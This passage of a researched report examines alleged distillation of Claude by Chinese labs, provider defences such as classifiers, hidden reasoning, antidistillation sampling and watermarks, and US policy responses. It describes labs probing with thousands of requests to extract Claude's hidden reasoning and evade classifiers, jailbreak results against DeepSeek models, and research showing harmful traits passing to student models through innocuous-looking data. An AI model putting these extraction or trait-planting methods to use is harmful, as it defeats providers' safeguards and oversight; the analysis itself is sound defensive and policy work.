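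There is little public evidence that student models overtake their teachers. Lambert's example, in a February post on Interconnects, is the period when Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus. Lambert attributes this largely to Anthropic having distilled Opus into Sonnet, and Anthropic had full access to both models. A company that only imitates Claude's answers will probably remain behind Claude, but one that goes on to train its model well may catch up or overtake it.

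### How much text is 16 million exchanges?

Anthropic measured the alleged distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in exchanges, but developers measure training data in tokens. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for Moonshot and MiniMax, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens.

The amount of new text could be much smaller. An agent's software normally sends the whole history of a task back to the model at every step. Suppose a task has 20 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. The first exchange involves 1,000 tokens and the last 20,000, so the average is 10,500, close to Lambert's lower figure. But the complete recording is only 20,000 tokens long, or 1,000 per exchange. At 20 exchanges per recording, 16 million exchanges would make 800,000 recordings, eight times as many as Raoof and colleagues used.

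The table compares these estimates with some published datasets used after the initial stage of training. The Olmo 3 figure comes from Lambert's post, and the others come from *Lecture 7* of the RLHF Book, also by Lambert.

| Data | Tokens (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Stanford Alpaca (2023) | 10 million |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 500 million |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | 10 billion |
| Olmo 3, fine-tuning data | 20 billion |
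| 16 million exchanges at 1,000 tokens each | 16 billion |
| 16 million exchanges at 10,000 tokens each | 160 billion |
| 16 million exchanges at 25,000 tokens each | 400 billion |

Even the lowest estimate is about as large as the largest public dataset, so the alleged campaigns were big enough to matter. They were also a cheap way to get data. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* gives the model's price in June 2026 as $50 per million output tokens, which puts the cost of 20 billion tokens at $1 million. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power, since a company that cannot buy enough chips can pay for answers computed on someone else's.

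However, the number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a developer gains. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to noticeably affect its next major model, yet Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved a model with 1,000 traces. Their model had never learned to reason at length, while DeepSeek already had R1, so Lambert may well be right about DeepSeek, although the number of exchanges alone does not establish this.

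### Is distillation central to Chinese progress?

The US agencies call distillation the core of the accused companies' work, and Anthropic also attributes much of Chinese progress to it. Just Security likewise argues that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". Lambert accepts that the data Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly collected could have meaningfully improved their models, but does not consider it crucial to Chinese laboratories' capabilities.

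In a later post, Lambert writes that distillation helps most near the start of fine-tuning, especially when a model enters a new field. Lambert's example is a benchmark of physics problems on which American models are far ahead. The developer still has much work to do after that, above all reinforcement learning, which now contributes a larger share of the final performance. In reinforcement learning, a model must learn from its own attempts, so a company cannot buy most of the training text from a competitor. Lambert also thinks that Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced Kimi K3. If so, the White House could be right that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 but wrong to credit Fable for Kimi K3.

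Others in the field expect that Chinese companies would suffer little lasting damage if American companies managed to stop distillation. Beren argues that Chinese companies could hire experts in China to write training data instead. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, which would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data.

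All of these parties have a stake in the question, including Lambert, who builds open models. But companies are unlikely to have run thousands of fake accounts if they thought distillation was worthless.

The experiments support parts of both positions. They show very large gains, but mostly for small student models that had no other help. A large Chinese developer has a strong base model and does its own reinforcement learning, and it could use an open-weight teacher if it lost access to Claude. Claude is therefore useful to such a company only to the extent that it is a better teacher than the next-best model. In the agent experiments, GPT-5.3-Codex had no advantage over GLM-4.7 as a teacher. But a company that spent months adapting its methods to Claude might gain more from it than academics gained from Codex, particularly in fields where open models are weak.

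On the public evidence, distillation saves Chinese developers time and money, but the agencies have not shown that it is the core of those developers' work. To measure the gain, a researcher would have to train three copies of one strong base model, the first on Claude's answers, the second on an open-weight model's answers, and the third on neither. All three would then need the same reinforcement learning, because a head start from fine-tuning may disappear during that stage. The researcher would measure how much longer the second and third copies took to reach the first one's level.

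Academics could run this on a modest scale. To measure the gain for the companies' actual models, investigators would still need the developers' records, ideally including tests of versions trained without the distilled data. If distillation were effectively blocked and Chinese models then fell further behind in the fields where they had relied on American models, that would also be evidence of a gain. Indirect distillation would complicate all of these methods, because if GLM or Kimi learned from Claude, a model trained on their outputs may benefit from Claude too.

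### Do safeguards survive?

Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. However, an early study by Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models wrote less toxic text as they trained on more ChatGPT data, because they had learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. Their data came from ordinary conversations, including refusals, whereas a company copying Claude might collect only programming tasks and mathematics.

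DeepSeek's safety tests from early 2025 give some idea of how Chinese open-weight models behave. DeepSeek asked several models 1,120 risky questions in Chinese and English, first directly and then with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o graded as unsafe.

| Model | Asked directly | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
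| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (open-weight) | 13.8 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open-weight) | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek's external filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |

DeepSeek chose the questions and had an interest in the outcome, so the good score for its own filter deserves some caution. The 85.9 percent is more believable because no company would want to publish it. People who run their own copy of R1 can leave the filter out. DeepSeek warns that they can also fine-tune a public model in ways that weaken its built-in protections.

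These results don't show that distillation removes safeguards. Qwen2.5 resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-4o. R1 did much worse than V3, although both come from the same base model, so the gap probably comes from their later training, where R1 differs mainly in its heavy reinforcement learning for reasoning. To test Anthropic's claim, researchers would have to compare one model before and after it was trained on Claude's outputs. The evidence better supports a narrower worry, that a dangerous ability is harder to control once it is in an open-weight model, however the developer put it there.

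### Hidden traits

A student may also inherit traits its developer did not mean to copy. Some are easy to see, such as a model introducing itself as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's reasoning. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that traits can also pass through data that seems unrelated to them. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that was not a number, fine-tuned a student on the lists, and asked for its favourite animal. The student now tended to prefer owls. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version *Nature* published in 2026, reports the same effect for harmful tendencies.

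Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model. If it worked between any two models, a developer could not make distilled data safe by reading it. Nature Asia notes that the traits were simple, such as favourite animals and trees, and that nobody yet knows how more complex traits might pass.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) narrows the conditions further. LoRA reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by training a small set of extra parameters and leaving the model's original ones unchanged. In experiments on open-weight models, Nief and colleagues found the effect with some sizes of this extra set, but not when they fine-tuned the whole model. The effect also depended on the prompt. Qwen normally mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers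 generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50 percent of answers when the test used the same standing instructions as the training, and in about 13 percent when the test used none. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether LoRA also explains the results that Cloud and colleagues got with GPT models.

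A Chinese company that trains its own base model on Claude's answers does not meet the first condition, so its model is unlikely to pick up Claude's hidden traits this way, whether good or bad. The risk is greater for companies that distil their own models, because the teacher and student often share a base model.

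## Can providers detect or prevent distillation?

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that new defences had reduced the amount of data that distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. The company measured this on its own service and called the evidence early. Several of its defences apply before a customer receives an answer, starting with checks on who may open an account. Other methods can only help a provider find out later whether a rival trained on its model's outputs.

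### Identity checks and regional limits

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, explains that when an account seems to operate from an unsupported country or to resell Claude, the company can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. In February, Anthropic had already tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters exploited most.

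These checks make accounts harder to get, but a determined developer can buy access from a reseller that holds many accounts under false or stolen identities. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 at once. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic had named Alibaba in a June letter to US lawmakers, yet it counted over 151 million exchanges from May to July, more than five times the figure in the letter, which covered about half as much time.

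Identity checks and country restrictions burden honest users. Students, researchers and start-ups have to prove who they are, and people in unsupported countries cannot get an account.

### Usage monitoring

A single distillation request can look like ordinary work, so Anthropic looks for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods, identical request patterns and coordinated timing. It then tries to attribute a group of accounts to one organization and act against them together. It also shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers.

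Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some of them less than two hours after they started, according to Xu Chao (许超) in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Banning accounts quickly limits how much they can collect. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. An account working at the average rate would collect about 70 exchanges in two hours and about 26,000 in a month.

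Monitoring can also lead a provider to suspect the wrong customer. On 24 November, an anonymous poster on the forum Hacker News claimed that Anthropic had accused their company of distilling Claude and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. According to KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026), the poster wrote that the company trained no models but ran automated tests whenever it changed its AI settings. KIberblick stresses that the story is unconfirmed and that the poster never published Anthropic's message. Such a mistake is still plausible, because automated tests, like distillation, use a program to send many similar requests and store the answers.

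Several commenters suspected a stolen API key, the secret code that identifies a customer's software to the provider. Thieves mostly find keys that customers have exposed by accident, and the provider then attributes the thief's requests to the customer. Anthropic's commercial terms make the customer responsible for all activity under its account.

### Thirty days of stored conversations

A provider has to keep requests for a while to spot a pattern across many of them. Some businesses had "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic did not store their prompts and answers. Anthropic ended that option for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026. Mythos 5 is a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for approved users. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic keeps all prompts and outputs from both models for 30 days, does not train on them, and then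 deletes them, with some exceptions.

According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*, Anthropic says it keeps conversations partly to detect abuse spread over many requests and to find cases where a safeguard blocked something harmless. The second reason serves ordinary users, since Anthropic can hardly correct a false alarm if it has deleted the conversation.

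The retention rule reduces confidentiality. A hospital or law firm may have promised its clients that no outside company would store their data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and that customers could not opt out. It also warns that data kept for safety monitoring might become visible to governments.

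Customers objected, and in September Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with Fable 5.1. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, Anthropic says this system gives businesses the same privacy as zero data retention while still letting the company police misuse.

It is unclear how much retention has helped against distillation. The June rule covered only Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, but the campaigns in Anthropic's September report mostly targeted its Opus models.

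### The distillation classifier

Anthropic uses classifiers to detect distillation. These are separate AI systems that flag requests that look like attempts to copy the model. Anthropic strengthened its existing classifiers for the launch of Fable 5. When one flags a request, Fable 5 hands it to a less capable model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes. That model is Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told of the switch. Fable 5's limits on AI development are a separate measure.

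Under this arrangement, called fallback, mistakes do less harm than they would with a refusal, because an honest user still gets an answer and knows that it came from a weaker model. A distiller also gets an answer, but the weaker model is less worth copying. This protection is only partial, since Anthropic alleges that Z.AI ran a campaign against Opus 4.8 itself.

By October, Anthropic had put a two-stage classifier on its main commercial models, including Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Xu reports that it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of harmless requests. This figure doesn't measure how many distillation requests the classifier misses, but Anthropic's September report gives a hint. One laboratory sent more than twelve thousand trial requests to find out which would expose Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's defences rejected the vast majority, but the few that succeeded were enough for the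 laboratory to launch a larger campaign.

Accounts that keep trying now face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by any safeguard with a false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent. Distillers therefore pay for failed attempts, but so do honest customers whose requests are blocked by mistake. One user in the Hacker News discussion complained that Claude had been flagged for "reasoning extraction" while working on tax forms.

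The classifier works best against requests for something unusual, such as Claude's hidden reasoning. A developer who asks ordinary programming questions and saves the answers gives it much less to detect.

### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic returns only a summary of Claude's reasoning and keeps the full trace encrypted. In September it alleged that several Chinese laboratories had recovered full traces anyway. With Fable 5.1 it added "preserved thinking", which stops new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation that Claude has already reasoned about. Older Claude models also cannot read the traces of newer ones.

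Anthropic tested how much summarizing a model's traces protects against distillation. Xu reports that a student model trained on full traces from Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summarized traces scored 71.8 percent.

Whether that is a large effect depends on the student's score before training. The summaries removed only about a sixth of the gain if the student started at 29.1 percent, as Qwen3-32B did in the experiments by Raoof and colleagues, but more than half if it started at 65 percent. Either way, a developer could reach 71.8 percent, a strong result, without getting around any protection of the reasoning. The DistillGuard experiments likewise suggest that hiding the reasoning protects some skills much better than others.

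Anthropic told Reuters that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" was 10 to 100 times lower than before, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). This figure covers only reasoning, so distillers may still collect summaries, answers and code. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so the safeguards would look better than they are if distillers had learned to avoid detection. Even so, a drop this large would be hard to explain if the safeguards had done nothing.

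Ordinary users can no longer follow the model's working and check it for errors. Some developers also had to rewrite their software to work with preserved thinking.

### Making the answers worse training data

A provider could instead show the reasoning but alter it so that students learn less from it. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani and colleagues, 2025), the teacher chooses its words with a hypothetical student in mind. The provider uses a small model of its own as a stand-in for the copier's student. Before the teacher writes each token, the method gives every candidate token *i* a score:

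$$s_i = \log p_i + \lambda\,\Delta_i, \qquad \Delta_i = \nabla \ell(\theta)\cdot\nabla \log q_i(\theta)$$

Here *p* is the teacher's normal probability for the token, *q* is the stand-in's probability, *θ* represents the stand-in's parameters, and *ℓ* is its loss on a task such as solving mathematics problems. Training on a token changes the student's parameters to make that token more likely. Δ measures whether the same change makes the student worse at the task, and *λ* sets how much weight this harm gets. The teacher then turns the scores back into probabilities and picks a token.

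Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60 percent, "then" 39 percent and "piano" 1 percent, and that *λ*Δ is 0 for "so" and 1 for the other two. The new probabilities are about 36, 63 and 2 percent. The teacher is now most likely to write "then", which reads just as well but is worse for the student, and it still almost never writes "piano".

A high *λ* spoils the training data more but also damages the teacher's answers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that measuring the teacher's accuracy is not enough, because a trace can end in the right answer and still be too garbled for a customer to use.

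Later methods rewrite the trace after the teacher has produced it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that students trained on rewritten traces scored around 10 percent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is close to random guessing. A variant that replaced only 30 tokens per trace had little effect. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes gentler changes that remove passages in which the model talks to itself and rearrange the intermediate conclusions, but keep the information for human readers. The loss is modest for a copier who would otherwise get only a summary. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 46.9 percent on the 2024 AIME after training on these traces, compared with 54.2 percent after training on the originals.

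Copiers may also notice that the traces are strange and throw them out. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) treats this as a game between provider and copier, and proposes altering only a few influential parts of each trace so that the rest stays coherent.

A more serious problem is that developers usually keep training a model after distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which small Qwen students learned first from spoiled traces and then from their own attempts. Some defences that looked effective after the first stage failed after the second. Traces mostly give a student a head start, so a student that starts poorly can still recover through reinforcement learning. Researchers who test a defence only on freshly distilled students therefore tend to overestimate it.

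### Watermarks that survive in a student

Other methods are meant to prove copying after it has happened. The best understood is watermarking, in which a provider gives a model's text a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. In a common design, the system uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each token, then makes green tokens slightly more likely. The lists change from one position to the next, so the pattern is hard to see without the key.

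A student that trains on enough of this text learns some of the preference for green tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander and colleagues, 2024) calls this "radioactivity", because the text contaminates models that train on it. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) sets out the test in simple form. An investigator feeds watermarked text into the suspect model and records, at each position *t*, the token *ŷ* that the model considers most likely to come next. The score is the share of these predictions that fall on the green list *G*:

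$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_t \in G_t\right]$$

If the lists are equally long, about half the tokens produced by a model that was never trained on watermarked text should be green. The investigator calculates how likely such a model would be to score *S* or higher by chance, using the same binomial formula that gives the odds of getting a certain number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The investigator must leave out repeated phrases, because a model may produce a green token merely by copying it from earlier in the text.

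For example, suppose a suspected model chooses green at 5,250 of 10,000 positions. A model not trained on the provider's outputs would average 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. The suspected model is five standard deviations above that average, which would happen by chance about once in three million tests. This is strong statistical evidence, even though a reader could not notice a 52.5 percent preference for green.

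Sander and colleagues, who had access to the student model's weights, detected training on watermarked text with a probability of error below 1 in 100,000, even when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning text carried the watermark. When the teacher's text had no watermark, they found detection difficult in the most realistic situations.

Outside investigators often lack that level of access. *Watermark Basins* (2026) notes that the strongest version of the test uses the copier's training traces, which they do not have. It proposes a test that needs only the suspect model's answers, and applies it to student models that have continued training on clean data. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) instead tries to strengthen the signal by adapting antidistillation sampling to favour the marked tokens that a student model learns most readily.

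A provider has to add a watermark before the copying happens, and the defences Anthropic listed in September do not include one. A watermark may also make every customer's answers slightly worse, because it sometimes causes the model to output a less probable word.

Even a very strong result can show only that a student trained on text from a particular teacher, not how the student's developer got that text. DeepSeek says it picked up OpenAI answers from the web. If those answers had carried a watermark, V3 might have tested positive even if DeepSeek had never broken OpenAI's terms.

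### Fingerprinting without a watermark

A fingerprint is a characteristic of the teacher's normal behaviour that a student tends to inherit. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) presents fingerprinting as a way to avoid planting a watermark in advance. The provider asks the teacher and the suspected student questions about the task it suspects someone copied, and looks for similarities that unrelated models would not share.

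It is hard to decide how much similarity indicates distillation, because many models learn from the same web pages. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) address this by training two groups of comparison models, one on the reasoning traces of the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, and the other only on reference answers. Chen and Du measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning, and used the results to judge whether a suspect model's score was more typical of the first group or the second. The test identified every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02, so it should wrongly flag about one in fifty models that were not distilled from the teacher.

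One in fifty may be good enough to start an investigation, but it is a weak basis for a public accusation, especially if a provider tests dozens of rivals. The comparison was also fairly easy, because the innocent models had not learned from any teacher's reasoning. The result therefore does not show whether the test could tell a student of Claude from a student of GPT. That could be the main question in a real dispute, because the accused developer may say it used an open-weight teacher such as R1.

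### Resold and published conversations

Account checks, monitoring and classifiers are all designed for cases where the distiller sends the requests. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company SenseTime instead bought conversations with Claude from data vendors. The users had reached Claude through other companies' apps and routing services, which recorded the conversations and sold them. Anthropic also alleges that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller of Claude and GPT, apparently to collect such conversations.

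Requests sent through a reseller come from people doing ordinary work, so nothing in their content would lead a classifier to flag them. Anthropic can look for the reseller's accounts, but banning them does not recover conversations the reseller has already sold. Training on published conversations is even harder to detect or prevent, because the user who posts them may have a legitimate account and no connection to the company that later trains on them. A dishonest reseller's users are also victims, since it may be selling their private conversations.

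Summarized reasoning still helps, because nobody can resell a trace that Claude never returned. A watermark would also help, since it stays in the text when the text is passed on. If the provider used a different key for each large customer, it might even be able to tell whose conversations were used to train the student model.

### Raising the cost and proving the copying

Bans, classifiers and hidden reasoning have made Claude harder to copy, and the distillers' behaviour provides some evidence of this. Anthropic reports that Z.AI tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up because the safeguards got in the way. Z.AI's employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model, which they considered less well protected.

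Google may now be facing the same shift. In December The Information reported that Chinese developers had turned to Gemini 4 after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026). According to Faisal's *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (2026), Google DeepMind noticed a surge in unusual demand and began banning accounts. The report relies on unnamed sources and does not identify the Chinese companies. If it is right, one provider's defences move some of the copying to its competitors, and distillers will lose much less than Anthropic's figures suggest.

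Providers also have a financial reason to do little about distillation, because distillers pay for what they use. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of such traffic.

None of these defences proves that a finished model learned from Claude. A provider would have a much stronger case with both logs of who collected the answers and a watermark in the student model than with either alone. Fingerprinting might eventually replace the watermark, but the tests so far are too small to support an accusation. Regional limits alone do little against a company that can pay a reseller, and altered outputs are unreliable against one that can afford reinforcement learning. Both are therefore weakest against the large developers that providers most want to stop.

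## How have governments responded, and is their position consistent?

A breach of a competition clause would normally concern only the provider and its customer. In May 2025 Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, advised Congress to "criminalize intentional distillation that violates terms of service", according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Congress has not done so, but US officials now treat large-scale distillation by Chinese companies as a threat to national security.

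Their argument starts with US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China to limit Chinese developers' computing power. A developer that trains on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation, benefits from computing that Anthropic already paid for. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a Washington think tank, therefore calls distillation a "loophole" in the chip controls. Just Security adds that China's armed forces use commercial AI, citing research that found dozens of military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models.

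Those contracts do not show that Claude or GPT contributed anything important to DeepSeek's models. The chip argument is also somewhat at odds with the administration's decision in January 2026 to relax its own controls. Instead of presuming that it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to commercial buyers in China, it began reviewing them case by case.

The terms of service still matter because officials need some way to distinguish acceptable distillation from unacceptable distillation. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accept that distillation is generally legitimate but object that the Chinese companies gained access in ways that violated the providers' terms. Each provider writes its own terms, so private companies largely decide which conduct the government regards as an attack.

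### What the government has done and proposed

As of early December 2026, no report shows that any of the bills below has become law or that the government has penalized a company for distillation.

| Measure | Conduct it covers | Power it creates | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | Industrial-scale distillation of American models by foreign entities | None | Issued 23 April 2026 |
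| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Extraction from closed-source American models by foreign adversaries | A public list of attackers, a vote on export restrictions, optional sanctions | Approved by a House committee in April |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Distillation attacks by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Voluntary standards | Announced in October |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal use of Chinese models and software built on them | A purchasing ban | Introduced in October |
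| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | Pentagon use of certain Chinese models and their derivatives | A purchasing ban | Approved by a Senate committee |
| Entity List designation | Activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy | Export restrictions, under existing law | Not used against distillation |
| Emergency sanctions order | Foreign misappropriation of frontier AI capabilities | Asset freezes and bans on transactions | Proposed by outside experts |

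The White House science office sent NSTM-4 to the heads of federal agencies. It concerns foreign campaigns that use coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, so an American company that distils Claude falls outside it. The memo names no companies (Defense One, 2026). The administration promised to tell American developers what it knows about the campaigns, help them coordinate their defences and work with them on best practices. It also promised to "explore a range of measures" to hold the foreign actors accountable, but did not choose any. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank IAPS, called for specific accountability mechanisms and for a policy that links distillation to chip access.

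### The AI Model Theft Act

Republican Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* on 15 April. The bill is meant to stop foreign adversaries from extracting "key technical features" of closed-source American models, whose owners keep the weights private.

Under the proposal, as described in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the executive branch would have 180 days to identify the foreign entities that had carried out extraction attacks and those that had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. It would publish a list of the attackers, report to Congress 30 days later, and update the report every year for three years. Officials from several departments would then vote on whether to restrict exports to each company. The president could also freeze the companies' property, but would not have to. *From Diagnosis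 to Deterrence* favours this discretion because it would let the president offer to postpone sanctions in return for a verifiable promise to stop the attacks.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. In June, Huizenga offered it as an amendment to a larger House bill. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass Huizenga's measure.

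Even supporters of the bill want changes. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, calls it a strong starting point but fears that it would discourage legitimate research. Ho Ying-chen (何映辰, 2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports an objection that the bill's definition of extraction relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. Those terms differ between companies and can change at any time, so a provider could turn lawful conduct into grounds for federal sanctions by changing its terms. Critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's capabilities instead.

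Ho also reports a concern that the government could list a company mainly on the word of the providers that accuse it. Critics want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each listing. That would be a considerable improvement, because outsiders cannot check most of the allegations now.

A Senate bill from August, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, has a different problem with definitions. Its opening statement lists weights and model architectures among the things attackers acquire through extraction, but ordinary distillation obtains neither. According to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, the AI Cyber Defense Act would leave the definition to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which would have to distinguish attacks from the normal sharing of open models before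 recommending defences.

Other proposals would restrict the finished models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and several other Chinese companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) explains that the ban would extend to models substantially derived from these, including through distillation. The Pentagon might then have to decide whether it could use Thinking Machines' Inkling, which was trained partly using Moonshot's Kimi. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and a Senate committee had approved the Senate's. The two chambers still had to agree on a common text.

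### Export restrictions and sanctions

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organizations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. Listing a developer mainly restricts its chip purchases and does not stop Americans from using its models.

The Commerce Department could add DeepSeek or Moonshot to the Entity List without a new law. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company's activities threaten US national security or foreign policy. In Just Security's view, the evidence of distillation meets that standard. A panel from several agencies approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies for the list in 2025. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The department added seven companies in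 Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand in November, but Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that the reason was a risk of diverting advanced chips.

The department listed Z.AI, then known as Zhipu AI, in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military, and yet the company is among the six that US agencies accuse of distillation. This does not fairly test whether a listing deters distillation, because refraining from distilling Claude would not have kept Z.AI off the list. But a company that cannot legally buy American chips may have more reason to distil American models.

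Just Security proposes to start with the Entity List and increase the pressure if the companies continue. The president would declare an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law that allows the government to block foreigners' property and prohibit dealings with them. An order under this law could forbid American cloud companies to rent computing power for AI training to the listed laboratories. It could also freeze the assets of the engineers and account resellers involved. If that failed, the government would freeze the assets of the laboratories themselves and of any company at least half owned by them.

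Full sanctions would also hurt American businesses, many of which have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Just Security acknowledges that sanctions would raise hard questions for these businesses. According to Zhou, the White House adviser David Sacks has suggested that the providers' own defences could make immediate government action less necessary. Anthropic's new safeguards would support his view if they work as well as the company reports, although they protect only Claude.

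### Why competitors hesitate to share information

Each provider sees only its own logs, so a group of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic bans can move to Google. If Anthropic passed on the network addresses and payment details, Google could close the accounts before they had collected much. Under the Theft Act, companies could report such details to the government in confidence. The White House also promised in NSTM-4 to help companies coordinate. Some already coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, but according to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that they shared little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allows.

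Antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit competition, and exchanging business information can help them do it. Sharing customer names, prices and sales volumes is riskier than sharing the address of a server that runs thousands of false accounts, because the address reveals little about anyone's business. If the providers also agreed that none of them would serve a certain developer, the developer could call this a boycott by its competitors.

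Shared warnings could also make mistakes more harmful. A customer whom Anthropic wrongly suspects of distillation can move to OpenAI today, but might lose access to both if Anthropic shared its suspicion.

Just Security expects that courts would accept narrow exchanges of security information after weighing any harm to competition against the benefits. Company lawyers would still have to assess each exchange, which would slow the response to accounts that may operate for only a few hours. The government addressed a similar problem in 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. Congress protected such sharing by law the next year. The Law Reform Institute, a policy organization, has asked both agencies for guidance on distillation. The guidance would have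 to distinguish between warning a competitor about an account and agreeing with that competitor not to serve the account's owner.

### China's response

China objects to the proposed penalties as well as to the allegations. On 17 June Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls to suppress Chinese companies. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who welcomed the delay in listing DeepSeek as a positive signal. In September, after the three US agencies published their advisory, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

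China can do little direct harm to American AI companies, because they have limited access to its market. Just Security considers restrictions on critical minerals the more serious threat. China has used them before, and the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths. The administration's reluctance to list DeepSeek suggests it takes the risk of retaliation seriously.

### The charge of inconsistency

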